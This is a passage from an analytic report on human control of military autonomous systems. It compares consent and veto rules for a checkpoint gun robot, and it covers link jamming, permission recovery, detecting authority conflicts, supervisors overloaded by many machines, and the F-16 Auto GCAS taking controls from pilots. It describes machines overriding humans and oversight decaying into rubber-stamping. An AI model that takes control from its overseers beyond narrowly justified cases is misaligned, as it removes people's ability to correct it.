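| Platoon commander hears about the dispute and answers | 7 | 45 m |
| Robot fires or lowers the barrier | 3 | 0 m |

The commander needs all seven seconds. If the car might carry a bomb and has to stop 45 metres short of the barrier, the commander has only four.

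The robot, the soldier and the barrier together need 13 seconds, however fast the car is going. The commander can have only what remains.

| Car's speed | Time to cover 300 m | Time left for the commander | Last person who can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | 30 s | 17 s | The commander |
| 54 km/h | 20 s | 7 s | The commander, just |
| 72 km/h | 15 s | 2 s | The soldier |
| 90 km/h | 12 s | None | Nobody; the default decides |

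When a car is travelling at 90 km/h, even the soldier answers a second too late, so an order to refer disputes to the platoon commander can work only for slower cars.

A busy soldier may also take longer than seven seconds to answer. *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) analysed results from 14 people who steered a simulated robot while judging whether pairs of rotated shapes were the same. They took 7.9 seconds on average to answer a shape question with one control system and 10.4 with another. The shapes were a low-priority side task, so a soldier would probably answer an alarm about a car faster. But a soldier who took 10.4 seconds would leave the commander less than four seconds.

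The robot can save time by alerting the commander and the soldier at the same moment, which gives each of them 14 seconds. But the commander then receives every alarm, including those the soldier would have agreed with, and a commander with four checkpoints may get two at once. The alert should include the robot's picture of the car so the commander can check the alarm. The captain of the Vincennes consulted an admiral who had no way to check the report of an F-14, so escalation took time and added no information.

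### What a late answer costs

When the soldier answers in time, a consent rule and a veto rule have the same result. The robot fires if the soldier approves and holds fire if the soldier objects. The rules differ only when the answer is late or never comes.

The error rates and harms assumed earlier for the checkpoint and for incoming missiles show how much this matters. If the soldier answers a share *q* of the robot's alarms in time, the total harm per 1,000 vehicles at the checkpoint is 400 − 168*q* under a consent rule and 840 − 608*q* under a veto rule. The table gives the results per 1,000 vehicles or radar tracks. The two cases use different units of harm, so the rules can be compared only within each case.

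| Alarms answered in time | Checkpoint, consent | Checkpoint, veto | Missiles, consent | Missiles, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 232 | 232 | 1,686 | 1,686 |
| 80% | 266 | 354 | 2,549 | 1,477 |
| 50% | 316 | 536 | 3,843 | 1,163 |
| None | 400 | 840 | 6,000 | 640 |

When the soldier answers half the alarms in time, the robot fires on 46 civilian vehicles and lets 38 attackers through under the veto rule. Under the consent rule, it fires on 6 civilian vehicles and lets 128 attackers through. The veto rule is still much worse, because a wrong shot counts as five times as bad as a missed attacker.

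The ranking reverses against missiles, where the veto rule does better the slower the soldier is. A soldier who always answers in time stops 34 wasted shots but also 108 shots at real missiles. An army with these figures should let the soldier stop an interceptor only for a specific reason, such as a friendly aircraft known to be on that bearing. The figures assume that most of the objects in the sky are missiles, which was far from true for the Patriot crews in Iraq.

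The calculation also assumes that the soldier is equally likely to answer late for every vehicle. In practice the soldier will probably take longest over the ambiguous cars, so answers will most often come too late where they would have been most useful. A veto window shorter than the soldier's reaction time, like the three seconds in the robot's attack mode, brings *q* close to zero by design.

### Four defaults, and a dead radio

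Once time has run out, the robot can hold fire, continue with what it was doing, withdraw or fire.

| Default | At the checkpoint | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The gun stays silent, and the barrier can still come down | A car bomb reaches the barrier |
| Continue | The robot finishes the last thing someone authorised | The authorisation is out of date |
| Withdraw | The robot backs away from the car | The road lies open |
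| Fire | The robot shoots | A family dies because nobody answered |

Holding fire suits the checkpoint partly because the robot can lower the barrier at the same time. If the driver is harmless, the soldier can raise it again. A good default is one whose mistakes people can undo. Where there isn't one, as with a drone eight seconds away, the army has to choose between two irreversible mistakes. The same robot can have different defaults for different actions. An uncrewed vehicle should usually continue if it has a casualty on board, but it can withdraw if it is only observing.

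A lost radio link complicates this because the robot receives nothing whether the soldier has chosen not to object or has a dead handset. Engineers can distinguish the two cases with a "heartbeat", a signal that the handset sends automatically at short intervals. If the robot treats two seconds without a signal as a lost link, detecting the loss takes a tenth of the time available.

Losing the link hardly matters under a consent rule, because the gun doesn't fire without the soldier's approval. It matters a great deal under a veto rule, where silence counts as acceptance, because a soldier with no link can't accept anything. A veto rule for the gun should therefore turn into a consent rule when the heartbeat signal stops. The exception is defence against missiles and drones, where the threat is just as urgent without the link.

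An enemy can exploit either rule by jamming the link between soldier and robot. A robot that needs consent can't fire while jammed, which helps an attacker who wants to get past it. Under a veto rule, the robot can still fire but the soldier can't stop it, which helps an attacker who wants it to kill civilians. If the soldier is close enough, a cable from the button to the gun prevents both attacks.

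Tessier and Dehais list impaired communication among the reasons a machine may take over a task from its operator. That is sensible for steering, since a moving robot without a driver has to do something. Applied to the gun, it would give the machine more authority when nobody can object. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot stay within its limits to stop or ask its operator, and a weapon without a communications link can only stop.

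### Losing permission fast and regaining it slowly

Failed links often come back, sometimes only for a moment. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that the danger comes when a link returns and proposes a rule: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately."

Oktenli's example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its data link drops, satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the view, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then a single clean position fix arrives, or the target's track holds steady for a few seconds. If the software uses the same limit to restore permission as to withdraw it, permission returns at once. When the signal hovers around that limit, the weapon repeatedly gains and loses permission to fire, which Oktenli calls "permission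 flapping". A thermostat avoids this by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

Under Oktenli's rule, a weapon immediately loses a permission if any mandatory condition for it fails. To regain the permission, the weapon needs good data for some time, confirmation from an independent source, fresh approval from an operator, or a combination of these. He also wants each permission tied to the evidence on which it was granted. If the soldier approves a shot at a white van and the robot's tracker then jumps to another white van behind it, the approval should lapse.

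An objection should outlast small changes in the evidence. Suppose the soldier stops the gun, the car passes behind a lorry for a second, and the robot assigns it a new track number when it reappears. If the software linked the objection only to the old number, the soldier has to object again, with less time to do so.

Critics can reply that an enemy who knows the rule will jam constantly and so create a safe area. Oktenli answers that the enemy is already jamming, and that a weapon with full permissions and poor data only "converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes that planners define in advance what a weapon may still do in a degraded state. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a set area.

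That works well against constant jamming but less well against jamming in bursts. Suppose the robot must have five seconds of clean data before it may fire again. A jammer that transmits for one second in every five never leaves it more than four clean seconds in a row, so the robot stays disarmed even though its data are good 80% of the time. Oktenli warns that bursts of interference could manipulate a weapon that recovers too easily, but slow recovery gives the enemy an easy way to keep a weapon from recovering at all. This is tolerable at the checkpoint, because the post has a barrier and soldiers with rifles, and fresh approval from the soldier could restore permission without the wait. It would not be tolerable at a post that relies on the robot to shoot down drones, and Oktenli accepts that short-range defences need a different recovery rule.

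His article is an argument without trial data, so it leaves open how long recovery should take. To find out, he proposes that testers jam and deceive the weapon, plot its permissions over time, and look for moments when a permission was restored too early or kept on outdated evidence.

### Conflict as something software can detect

Permissions are easier to manage for each part of the robot than for the robot as a whole. Tessier and Dehais take this approach in their theory, which treats authority as a relation between two parties over one resource, such as the gun, the steering or the barrier. Whatever one party gains, the other loses, so if the robot obtains a control guarantee over the steering, the soldier can no longer steer, even while the robot stands still. Authority also depends on who the other party is. For example, a soldier may be entitled to take the gun from the robot but not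 from the platoon commander.

Two parties have equal authority over a resource in only two situations. Tessier and Dehais call it cooperation when both have only access and must wait for each other to let go, and competition when both can pre-empt each other. Neither is acceptable for a gun. A soldier shouldn't have to wait for the robot to release the trigger, and a stop button is almost useless if the robot can resume firing after each interruption. The soldier needs a guarantee that the robot cannot override a stop.

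A conflict can be defined as a state in which one party's goal prevents the other from achieving its own. Software can look for conflicts by estimating what the robot, the operator and the interface between them are doing and comparing this with a model of how they should behave. Once it finds a conflict, it can plan a different action, transfer authority over a resource, or change what the operator sees, for example by blanking the screen, as in the Toulouse experiments.

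Pizziol and colleagues describe a case from July 2011 that shows what detection could involve. The French aerospace laboratory Onera was flying an uncrewed helicopter along a planned route, first to waypoint alpha and then to waypoint beta. When it began to rain, a safety pilot took manual control to land and happened to fly over alpha on the way. The software registered that the first leg was complete, but the ground team's procedure was suspended while the pilot had control, so the update was lost. When the rain stopped, the pilot switched the automation back on and the helicopter set off for beta. The team, about a dozen people besides the pilots, expected it to head for alpha, thought it had failed and began to panic.

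Pizziol and colleagues drew the episode as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from state to state as events occur. The software's token had moved on to the second leg, while the humans' token was stuck on the first because it needed a message that would never come again. A program can find such a deadlock without a list of every possible misunderstanding. Pizziol and colleagues found the same pattern in a case where an airliner's pilot changed the autopilot's mode and unknowingly cancelled its preparation to level off. The aircraft then climbed through its target altitude.

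This kind of deadlock could happen at a checkpoint if the robot has switched to a veto rule and the soldier believes it is still under a consent rule. The soldier waits for a request for approval that never comes, while the robot waits three seconds for an objection, receives none, and fires.

Pizziol and colleagues suggest either allowing the change only as a shared decision or informing the other party of it. They add that informing a person may not work, because the person may miss or misread the message. If there is time, a shared decision is the safer way to switch from consent to veto.

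The method has limits. The researchers built both models afterwards, from written procedures. A simple dispute about a car also blocks nothing in such a model, because the robot may legitimately classify the car as hostile while the soldier classifies it as civilian. The software can detect that conflict only by comparing the two classifications, so the soldier has to enter one.

### Two drivers for one robot

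Researchers have studied competition for a resource using mobile robots that both an operator and a program can control. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, part-funded by Britain's Ministry of Defence, 12 volunteers sent a wheeled robot through a university building to look for hazard signs and for soft toys that represented disaster victims. The robot could drive itself to a chosen point, or the volunteer could steer it with a joypad. In one condition only the volunteer could switch between these modes, and in another a program could too.

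The program compared the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed of an ideal robot on a clear route. If the robot fell too far behind for long enough and was not reversing, the program changed the mode. An earlier test in a simulator had gone well. The program rarely stepped in, and people finished faster and found the work easier when it could change the mode.

In the real building, the number of switches per run rose from 9.08 to 15.08 when the program could also switch. The program made only 3.42 of the 15.08, so the volunteers were switching more often too. Some had driven closer to a sign to read it or were struggling through a narrow gap. The program treated their slow progress as poor driving and took over, and the volunteers took control back. Runs with more interventions by the program took longer. The struggle for control may have wasted time, or the program may have stepped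 in more often for people who were already slow.

The designers had included a lockout that kept the program from switching modes again for a couple of seconds after each change. It didn't prevent the struggle, because a pause alone doesn't resolve a disagreement. A person reading a sign still wants control when the lockout ends. At the checkpoint, with a two-second lockout on the gun, a soldier who thinks the car is harmless would have to object again every two seconds until the car arrives.

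Later designs give the program more information about what the operator is doing. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022) describes a program with ranked rules that take account of the operator's attention and intentions. When two rules conflict, the program follows the higher-ranked one. Compared with the older program, average conflicts fell from 9.92 to 4.77 and collisions from 1.23 to 0.23. The ranking matters most when a robot is moving slowly, because the program should yield if the soldier is steering deliberately but help if the soldier has looked away.

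The same work describes schemes in which control changes hands only by consent, or in which one side concedes after a certain time. A timed concession guarantees that the struggle ends, but it also sets a default winner, the side that can hold out longer. If the robot must concede the steering after two seconds and the soldier never has to, the designers have decided in advance that the soldier will prevail after two seconds.

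Ramesh and colleagues tried to prevent conflicts by acting earlier. Their program divides the route into areas, checks ahead for rough ground or sensor noise, and selects the mode in which a robot has performed better in such conditions. Participants counted 55% fewer conflicts than with the older program, and an observer counted 65% fewer. Participants finished no faster, however, and spent more of the time steering by hand. The program also depended on a prepared table of known hazards, which isn't available for a road in a war zone.

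One participant preferred the older program because its mistakes were silly and easy to correct, whereas the new one might make cleverer mistakes that were harder to notice. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures success by the number of conflicts, because that number falls both when the machine makes fewer mistakes and when people stop noticing them.

### When a takeover is worth its cost

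*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) replaces such rules of thumb with a calculation. In its model, Flip-Team, the human and the machine are a team with a single shared objective, and exactly one of them has control at any moment.

Suppose the machine has control. Let *D* be the advantage of human control, meaning how much lower the expected future cost would be if the human took over. Let *h* be the cost of switching, such as the attention it takes and the risk of a clumsy handover. Override propensity, *p*, is the probability that the human actually intervenes when intervention is called for and the machine has not asked for it. A takeover costs *h* and brings the advantage *D* only with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is at least *h*, or

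*D* ≥ *h* / *p*.

In the full model, these quantities depend on several variables at once, such as a drone's altitude and speed, but the rule is easier to follow with a single number for each. If the switching cost is 2, the threshold is 2.5 for an attentive operator with a propensity of 0.8 and 10 for an inattentive one with a propensity of 0.2. If human control would save 6, the attentive operator should take over, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 6 − 2 = 2.8. An attempt by the inattentive operator would lose 0.8 on average.

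The machine can also offer to hand over. The transfer is then certain, but the machine's side of the switch has a cost of its own. If that is also 2, a handover costs 4 in total and saves 6, so the team gains 2 even with the inattentive operator. With the attentive operator, a handover becomes better than an override only when *D* exceeds 10. (These figures come from comparing the costs directly. The theorem as printed would already hand over to the inattentive operator when *D* passes 2.5, although a handover that saves 3 and costs 4 is a loss.)

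The practical advice is for a machine with an inattentive supervisor to ask for help instead of waiting for an objection. Banik and Hovakimyan likewise suggest alerting the operator, or making the switch easier, when propensity is low. But a machine can only ask if it can tell that the human would do better, so a robot that has confidently classified a family car as hostile has no reason to ask.

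The model divides by *p* because it counts the switching cost even when a takeover fails. That assumption needs care before anyone applies the model to a weapon. It is reasonable for a soldier who turns away from a second car and tries to intervene but is too late, and less so for one who never notices the problem and so spends no effort. If the model counted the switching cost only for successful takeovers, the threshold would be 2 for both operators.

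The model's method of estimating propensity is also doubtful. It counts how often the operator intervened while the machine had control and had not asked for help, whether or not there was any reason to intervene. An operator who rightly leaves a good machine alone 99 times out of 100 would get a propensity of 0.01, and the model would rate this person as unreliable.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set altitude in three seconds. A control program played the human, and they set its propensity by hand at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4 for successive parts of the descent. They left calibrating propensity on real operators for later work. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, which was 6% lower than when the simulated human always had control (43.2) and 11% lower than when the machine did (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35% and 47%, which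 contradicts its own results.

A simpler rule that handed control to the human whenever the drone was too far from its target had a cost of 55.3, higher than leaving either party in control throughout. It switched control in response to an error regardless of whether that would help, much as the program in the university building did. This result is more useful than the small reduction in cost, though it also comes from one simulated task.

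### One supervisor, many machines

A soldier who has seven seconds to answer one robot may have no time left to answer another. If each robot raises alarms at random, once a minute on average, and each alarm takes the soldier seven seconds to handle, standard queueing theory gives the average time from an alarm to the soldier's answer.

| Robots | Share of the soldier's time in use | Average time to an answer |
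|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7.5 s |
| 3 | 35% | 9 s |
| 6 | 70% | 15 s |
| 8 | 93% | 56 s |

With six robots, the soldier is still free nearly a third of the time, but the average answer takes longer than the 14 seconds available as the car approaches. With nine, the queue grows without limit. As more answers come late, more attackers get through under the consent rule and the robots kill more civilians under the veto rule, even though the robots are no less accurate. Adding robots to a post without adding soldiers therefore changes the results of either rule.

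The soldier can avoid the queue by spending less time on each alarm. Two seconds per alarm is fast enough to keep up easily with six robots, but the soldier needs five seconds just to look at a car. Most people in that position would probably start approving whatever the robot recommends.

Officers in headquarters face the same pressure. In June 2026, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices to see how well they suit such software. In one scenario, a system continuously reassigns tasks as the condition of units changes. The system's output, not the number of staff, determines how many items each officer must watch, so officers have the least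 time to intervene when the fighting is most intense.

Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine, so the rate alone can't show which has happened. If a system is right 99.9% of the time, an officer who checks every recommendation perfectly will reject about one in 1,000. More than a third of batches of 1,000 will contain no errors, and in those batches the officer's record will be identical to that of an officer who approves everything without checking.

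They recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording the reasons, which are more informative than the rate. A reason such as "red cross on the door" shows that somebody looked, while a rejection rate of zero could mean that the system is good or that the officer is not paying attention. Richard and colleagues do not assess how to prove that supervision works, because this requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover.

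Testers can directly check whether an officer is reviewing recommendations by inserting some that are known to be wrong and counting how many the officer catches. This is easy in an exercise. During operations, the software would have to block any action that followed from a planted error, and officers would have to know that such tests occur without knowing when. Response times are also useful, since an officer who approves a strike in one second has not read the file. Testers should repeat both measurements with one, three and six machines, because an officer who catches nearly every error from one machine may catch few from six. The number of machines at which performance drops is the limit on how many that officer should supervise.

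Such tests need more planted errors than armies may expect. An officer who catches all 20 planted errors in a test could still have a miss rate as high as one in seven, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a miss rate of no more than one in 100, the officer would have to catch all of about 300 planted errors. The result holds only for the workload tested.

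## When may the machine take control from the human?

Many US fighter jets carry software that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The software, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It acts without the pilot's consent and blocks some of the pilot's inputs while it works.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a 2016 training flight in which a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g, or eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor in another aircraft shouted "Two recover" over the radio. Less than four seconds before impact, the software rolled the jet upright and pulled it into a 5 g climb. The instructor did not know whether the student or the software had done it until he watched the cockpit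 video.

No warning could have saved this student. Pilots who black out this way are completely incapacitated for 12 seconds on average and need another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

### From terrain map to pull-up

Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe how the system works in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. Navigation equipment locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground ahead. The instant the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

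The predicted path is the one the aircraft would follow if it began its recovery now. A jet can therefore dive at a ridge for several seconds without triggering the system, as long as a hard pull-up would still clear the ridge.

### What the order of priorities means in a dispute

The designers gave the system three requirements and ranked them. Shapiro gives the official wording, which the middle column condenses.

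| Priority | Requirement | If the pilot and the software conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do no harm | Never lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or create a new danger | If the software cannot verify its data, it stays out, and the pilot's choice stands even if it is wrong |
| 2. Do not impede | Let the pilot fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation | The pilot prevails until almost the last moment |
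| 3. Avoid the ground | Pull up when a collision is imminent | The software prevails for a few seconds, unless the pilot cuts it off |

Avoiding the ground is the lowest priority of a ground collision avoidance system, after not endangering the aircraft and not interfering with the pilot. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, by the FAA VAIL Project, a group that builds open-source versions for other aircraft, explains why. Software with a faulty orientation sensor might pull the aircraft into the ground, so it should switch itself off if it cannot confirm which way is up. If a system keeps interfering with normal flying, pilots turn it off and lose all its protection. The ranking accepts that some aircraft will crash because the software was unsure and did nothing.

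### The 1.5-second budget

A nuisance activation is an intervention that the situation did not require. Earlier designers had tried to define it by height above the ground. In 1997 the American team, with Sweden as a partner, measured it in time instead. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended.

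The researchers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was forceful and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull would still clear the ground. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, explain that a pilot may consider a gentle recovery unnecessary because they could have waited longer and pulled harder.

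Even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably. A warning that gives the pilot two seconds comes half a second too early by the pilots' own standard, so Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid nuisance warnings. The F-16 may still prompt its pilot, as Shapiro describes, but its safety can't depend on the pilot responding. A study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes was unchanged despite numerous ground-warning systems.

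Automating the recovery removes the pilot's reaction time, so the designers could use the 1.5 seconds as a margin for errors in the map, the aircraft's position and the predicted manoeuvre. A jet flying at 200 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time.

### Why the pilot lost part of the override

Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft, so the test team first let them override the recovery at any time. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer on the project, recalled in an account published by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. In some recoveries, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet. Speed explains part of this loss, since a jet diving vertically at 200 metres per second falls about 200 feet in 0.3 seconds.

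These tests and discussions with F-22 test pilots changed the team's mind. The final design stops the pilot from rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery but lets the pilot pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits. The pilot can switch the system off by hitting a paddle at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 8.6 kg).

The restrictions depend on what an input would do and how likely it is to be deliberate. Pulling harder helps the aircraft clear the ground, while a small sideways movement could be a reflex and can be fatal. A push of 19 pounds is unlikely to be an accident. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, the software has pre-emption over the controls but no control guarantee, because the pilot can always take back control.

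A disoriented pilot may feel certain that the jet is upright when it is upside down, and may use the override switch to cancel the automatic recovery that would have saved it. The designers could have prevented this by leaving out the switch, but then a pilot would have had no way to stop a faulty system.

### Aircraft saved and aircraft lost

The latest official tally of Auto GCAS saves appears to be from April 2022, when the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 13 pilots saved in those 12 F-16s. Adding the pilots of the three single-seat F-22s brings the total to 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

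In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave the same F-16 figures as minimums (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). Either no F-16 has needed saving for more than four years, or nobody has updated the public count.

Counting a recovery as a save means judging what would have happened without the software. The unconscious student would almost certainly have died. The U.S. Department of Defense describes another case in which the pilot realised the danger and began to pull up, but the software had already started the recovery. That pilot might have survived without the software.

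The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 with the system had flown into the ground in over eight years of service. The death of a pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, is an obvious case to check against that claim. Popular Science reports that he blacked out during training in 2018. Only about two-thirds of F-16s had the system, compared with all active F-22s, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

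A fairer test would compare ground collisions per flying hour in jets with and without the system. Leaving out flying hours has misled the Air Force before. The study Colonel Pete Mapes received when he reviewed the programme in 2003 did not include them. Once he added them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in ground collisions, which make up three quarters of all F-16 deaths.

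Taiwan's F-16Vs did not yet have the automatic ground collision avoidance system when one crashed into the sea in January 2026. Taiwan then wrote to a US Air Force general asking for faster installation, and the United States released new flight software for testing in July, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

### Do pilots trust it?

By autumn 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 under the conditions tested. But testers fly toward the ground to make the system react, so these tests provide little evidence of how often it would interrupt a pilot who was in no danger.

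Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers who had worked on the system to choose the highest level of automation they would accept for it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, 80% chose level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human. In a companion study, 65% of test pilots chose the same level. On average, the engineers also reported trusting the system slightly less than its capability warranted.

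These results suggest that people who value control will give some of it up to a system they have tested thoroughly. But the results date from before the system entered service, and squadron pilots had not spent years studying its data. Niedober and colleagues warned that pilots who did not know the system might resist it.

### The same idea in a light aircraft

*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a version of the system for small propeller aircraft. It protected the aircraft in 98.45% of more than 60,000 simulated cases. Many of the failures happened in steep mountains at speeds so low that the aircraft could barely stay in the air.

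The researchers then ran the software on records of more than 8,000 real flights by Cessna 172s near Van Nuys airport in California to see when it would have taken control. In 34.05% of the flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once. That is at least 2,700 unnecessary takeovers in a little over 3,000 flying hours, or nearly one an hour.

Most of them would have happened close to an airport, where pilots fly near the ground on purpose. Some pilots were practising emergency landings, and others were touching down and taking off again without stopping. The software suppresses itself near runways, but not reliably enough. In the simulations, it also usually acted while the aircraft was still comfortably clear of the terrain. The 34% is an estimate because the researchers had to reconstruct the aircraft's bank and pitch angles, which the flight records did not include. At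 least one false activation came from an error in the recorded altitude.

The problem is harder for a light aircraft than for a fighter. A fighter has enough thrust to need only one manoeuvre, levelling its wings and climbing. A light aircraft climbs poorly, so the software has to choose between climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. In the simulations, the left turn protected the aircraft 96.61% of the time and the right turn 98.78%.

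A 98% protection rate is therefore not enough to justify an override. An instructor who made ten such flights a week could expect unnecessary takeovers on three or four, some just before landing, and would have good reason to switch the system off.

### The Navy and Israel

The US Navy took much longer than the Air Force to adopt automatic recovery. The Navy acknowledged in budget documents, quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), that the technology might have prevented several deadly F/A-18 crashes in the previous 20 years.

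The first Navy version is for older F/A-18 Hornets, which the Marine Corps still flies. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) reports that the system gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot misses them. It cannot add power, because the Hornet's throttles are manual. Two squadrons tested it on 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 over desert and mountains to look for false alarms, and found only minor anomalies. Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Burchett, who commanded one of the squadrons, said that taking control away from a pilot required "extreme diligence". NAVAIR planned to start installing the system in early 2026.

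In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported that the Navy would begin installing automatic recovery on its newer Super Hornets and on Growlers, the electronic-warfare version. Israel's defence ministry has also signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to fit the system to its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

### Do the same conditions hold on the ground?

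Five conditions make the override acceptable on a fighter: software can measure the danger, the intervention lasts seconds, pilots almost never intend to hit the ground, false alarms are rare, and the pilot can stop the system. The table applies these conditions to three actions a ground robot or vehicle might take to protect a soldier.

| Condition | Dragging a soldier to cover | Blocking a soldier's path | Taking over evasive driving |
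|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable danger | Seldom, since it depends on the enemy's next shot | Yes for a mapped minefield, no for a suspected ambush | Yes for a wall or a tracked missile, no for an ambush |
| Brief action | Perhaps ten seconds | No natural end | Seconds for braking, longer for an escape |
| Almost uncontested goal | Only if the soldier is unconscious | Often contested | Contested if bystanders are in the way |
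| Rare false alarms | Needs testing | Needs testing | Needs testing |
| Human cut-off | A comrade may have to use it | A stop button, if the soldier has a free hand | A switch on the steering wheel |

The F-16's false alarms are rare largely because the software can wait until the last safe moment to take control. It can calculate that moment because the ground stays where the map shows it. But a rifle bullet fired from 300 metres away arrives in about half a second, which is too little time to pull a soldier out of the way. To protect the soldier, a robot would have to act before the shot, based on a guess about what the enemy was going to do.

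The soldier may also have a reason to stay in the open, such as covering a comrade's retreat. Being dragged ten metres at one metre per second would stop the soldier from shooting for ten seconds, and could worsen a spinal injury that the robot cannot detect. If "do no harm" comes first, the robot should leave a conscious soldier alone unless he or she asks for help.

Like the student in the F-16, an unconscious soldier has no decision to override and an obvious interest in being moved. But a soldier who lies still under fire may be hiding. Under a veto rule, the robot could vibrate a handset and start dragging the soldier if nobody pressed a button within three seconds. A hiding soldier who missed the signal would then be pulled into view. Requiring a comrade's consent would avoid that mistake, but the robot would have to leave a wounded soldier where he or she fell if no comrade could answer.

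Having a robot block a soldier's path works best where the danger is fixed and mapped, such as at the edge of a minefield. Even there, the map may be out of date, and a soldier under fire may judge the mines to be the smaller risk. An aircraft's automatic recovery ends once the aircraft is clear of the ground, but a robot can block a doorway indefinitely, so its designers would have to set a time limit. If the soldier is walking into the robot's line of fire, the robot can hold fire and leave the soldier free to move.

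Suppose a soldier wants to reach a bleeding passenger in a stopped car, but the checkpoint robot the soldier operates blocks the way because it scores the car 0.7 for "hostile". The robot has no equivalent of a terrain map to settle their disagreement about the car, so it is justified in warning the soldier but not in physically blocking them.

Driving comes closest to the fighter's case. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 22.5 metres to stop. Software can calculate the last moment to brake before a wall or a ditch, and a mistaken stop usually does little harm, though it could be deadly in an ambush.

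Evading a weapon is harder. The US Air Force and Lockheed Martin have been working on AI that would dodge surface-to-air missiles much as Auto GCAS avoids the ground, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance*. In February 2026, AIAA's *Air Force Demonstrates Missile Evasion Using Onboard Tactical AI* reported that an experimental jet had evaded a simulated missile. A truck could in principle evade a missile too. A missile fired from two kilometres away at 200 metres per second takes ten seconds to arrive, long enough for a sensor to track it. But a truck that swerves may hit a pedestrian, and an enemy who has learned which way it swerves can put a mine there.

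The F-16's restrictions on the pilot's inputs do not transfer well to trucks either. Blocking sideways inputs makes sense on the F-16 because they only reduce the chance of clearing the ground. The equivalent in a truck would let the driver brake harder but not steer, yet a driver who steers against the software may have seen a child that the truck's sensors missed. The driver should therefore be able to take back the steering with a firm turn of the wheel, even though some drivers will do so by reflex and turn back into danger.

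Dependence on satellite navigation is another weakness. AFRL notes that Auto GCAS relies on GPS as well as its terrain database, and an enemy can jam GPS. A protective system that shuts down when it loses its position does no harm by itself, but a driver who has come to depend on it may notice too late that it is off. The vehicle needs to make the shutdown obvious before the driver enters the dangerous stretch of road.

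An army could settle much of the question about false alarms before letting any vehicle take control. It could have drivers approach obstacles and record when they brake, as the researchers did with pilots in 1997. It could then run the software on recordings of ordinary journeys, as Hook and colleagues did with the Cessnas. The recordings should include convoys that drive close together and drivers who leave the road on purpose, which are the ground equivalents of practice landings.

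## May the machine refuse an order to fire?

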